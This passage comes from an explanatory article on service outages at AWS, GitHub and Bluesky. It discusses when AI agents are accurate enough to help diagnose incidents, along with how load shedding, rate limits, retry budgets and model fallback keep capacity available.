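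Faster diagnosis could help too. AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to find the faulty address record, while leases on servers kept expiring. An agent that found the cause in five minutes might have saved more than 45 minutes overall, because fewer leases would have expired, leaving a smaller backlog. On 9 February, GitHub's engineers quickly identified the change in refresh times but needed much longer to understand why read traffic kept rising.

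An outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026 suggests how hard such a diagnosis can be. Hochstein's Surfing Complexity analyses an account by Jim Calabro, one of Bluesky's engineers. A new internal service sent fewer than three requests a second, but some were for 15,000 to 20,000 items. Each item needed its own connection to a temporary data store, and each connection needed a numbered port. A typical Linux system has 28,232 available ports, and a port stays blocked for about a minute after its connection closes.

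Bluesky kept up to 1,000 connections open for reuse, so a request for 15,000 items opened about 14,000 new ones. Two such requests within a minute would need 28,000 new ports, but only 27,232 were free. An alarm on the number of requests would have detected nothing unusual. The errors then filled the logs, and writing the logs used up memory, which caused further failures. The engineers improvised a fix by connecting from additional local addresses, each with its own set of ports.

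This is a clear case of extension, since nobody had planned the workaround. The workaround depended on knowledge from technical manuals, and a language model may well have that knowledge. Hochstein admits that he would have misread the error message that Calabro interpreted correctly. An agent that suggested the right reading would have helped an engineer like him.

How often an agent has to be right depends on what its mistakes cost. If a correct diagnosis saves a minutes and a wrong one wastes b minutes, consulting the agent saves time on average when its success rate q satisfies

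q > b/(a + b)

Suppose a correct diagnosis from an AI agent saves an hour. If engineers need 20 minutes to reject a wrong one, the agent saves time on average when it is right more than 25 per cent of the time. If the agent acts by itself and a wrong action prolongs the outage by three hours, it has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. An agent could therefore be useful as an adviser well before it is safe to let it restart servers.

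Neither AWS's account nor GitHub's August report gives a success rate for AI agents in incident response, so we can't tell from these outages whether agents meet either standard. A company could measure the success rate by giving an agent the data that engineers had at the start of each past incident. The company would have to use incidents it had never described publicly, because a model may have learned the published explanations during training. The test should also include false alarms, since an agent that finds a fault in every healthy system would waste a lot of time.

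### What operators do to keep capacity

The strongest evidence that automation relieves saturation comes from tools simpler than language models. *Load shedding* turns away less important requests so that the others succeed, and a *rate limit* caps how many requests a user or program may send in a given time. GitHub's overload protection for code storage let it serve 6.4 per cent more traffic and cut the longest delay by 78 per cent. Automatic traffic management also helped GitHub relieve a severe traffic spike in December 2025, although engineers still had to find the source.

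Operators have to limit retries as well, because programs usually repeat a request that fails. If a share f of attempts fails and a program retries up to k times, each original request produces on average

A = 1 + f + f² + … + f^k

With three retries, A is 1.9 when half the attempts fail and 4 when all of them do. A slightly overloaded service can thus receive several times its normal traffic when it is least able to handle it. A *retry budget* that limits retries to 10 per cent of original requests keeps A at or below 1.1. After the August outages, GitHub began applying such budgets between its services, along with retry limits and varied waiting times.

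| Measure | What automation did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Add capacity | Scaled services whose limits its rules covered | Correct the rules after 17 August, install machines, redesign services |
| Shed or slow work | Protected code storage from overload | Set and adjust the limits on 26 August |
| Use a neighbour | Sent requests to other AI models when one failed on 27 August | Force a failing database region offline on 20 August |
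| Notice trouble | Detected the rise in errors on 17 August | Trace it to load balancers at one data centre |
| Set priorities | Applied rules that engineers had chosen | Decide which work could wait during the AWS outage |

Kimi K3 is one of the AI models available through GitHub's coding assistant. On 27 August its provider had a fault, and at the peak more than half of the requests to the model failed. Users who let the system choose a model noticed nothing, because it sent their requests to a different one. That model could handle them because it did not depend on the failing provider.

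Automation works well when designers know which resource can run out, can measure it and have chosen the remedy in advance. It can then act within seconds, before a queue grows long enough to cause further problems. People handled most of the response when the automation was measuring the wrong thing or when its normal response made matters worse. They also called in other teams. On 17 August, engineers from across the affected services worked together, and AWS engaged the teams for all its affected services as soon as the outage began.

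Setting priorities is partly a technical task. During the AWS outage, engineers slowed background work in Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand, so that requests needing an immediate response could get through. Someone had to decide that the background work could wait, but software can apply the same decision in the next outage.

Other decisions affect the reserve months later. GitHub says it puts availability first, then capacity, then new features, and it has moved staff from other work to reliability. According to its June report, GitHub stopped shifting traffic to Microsoft's Azure cloud for about a month after an incident on 21 May showed problems there. The pause delayed capacity that GitHub badly needed, but continuing could have caused further outages. By late August, Azure carried about 58 per cent of GitHub's load, up from 12 per cent in May.
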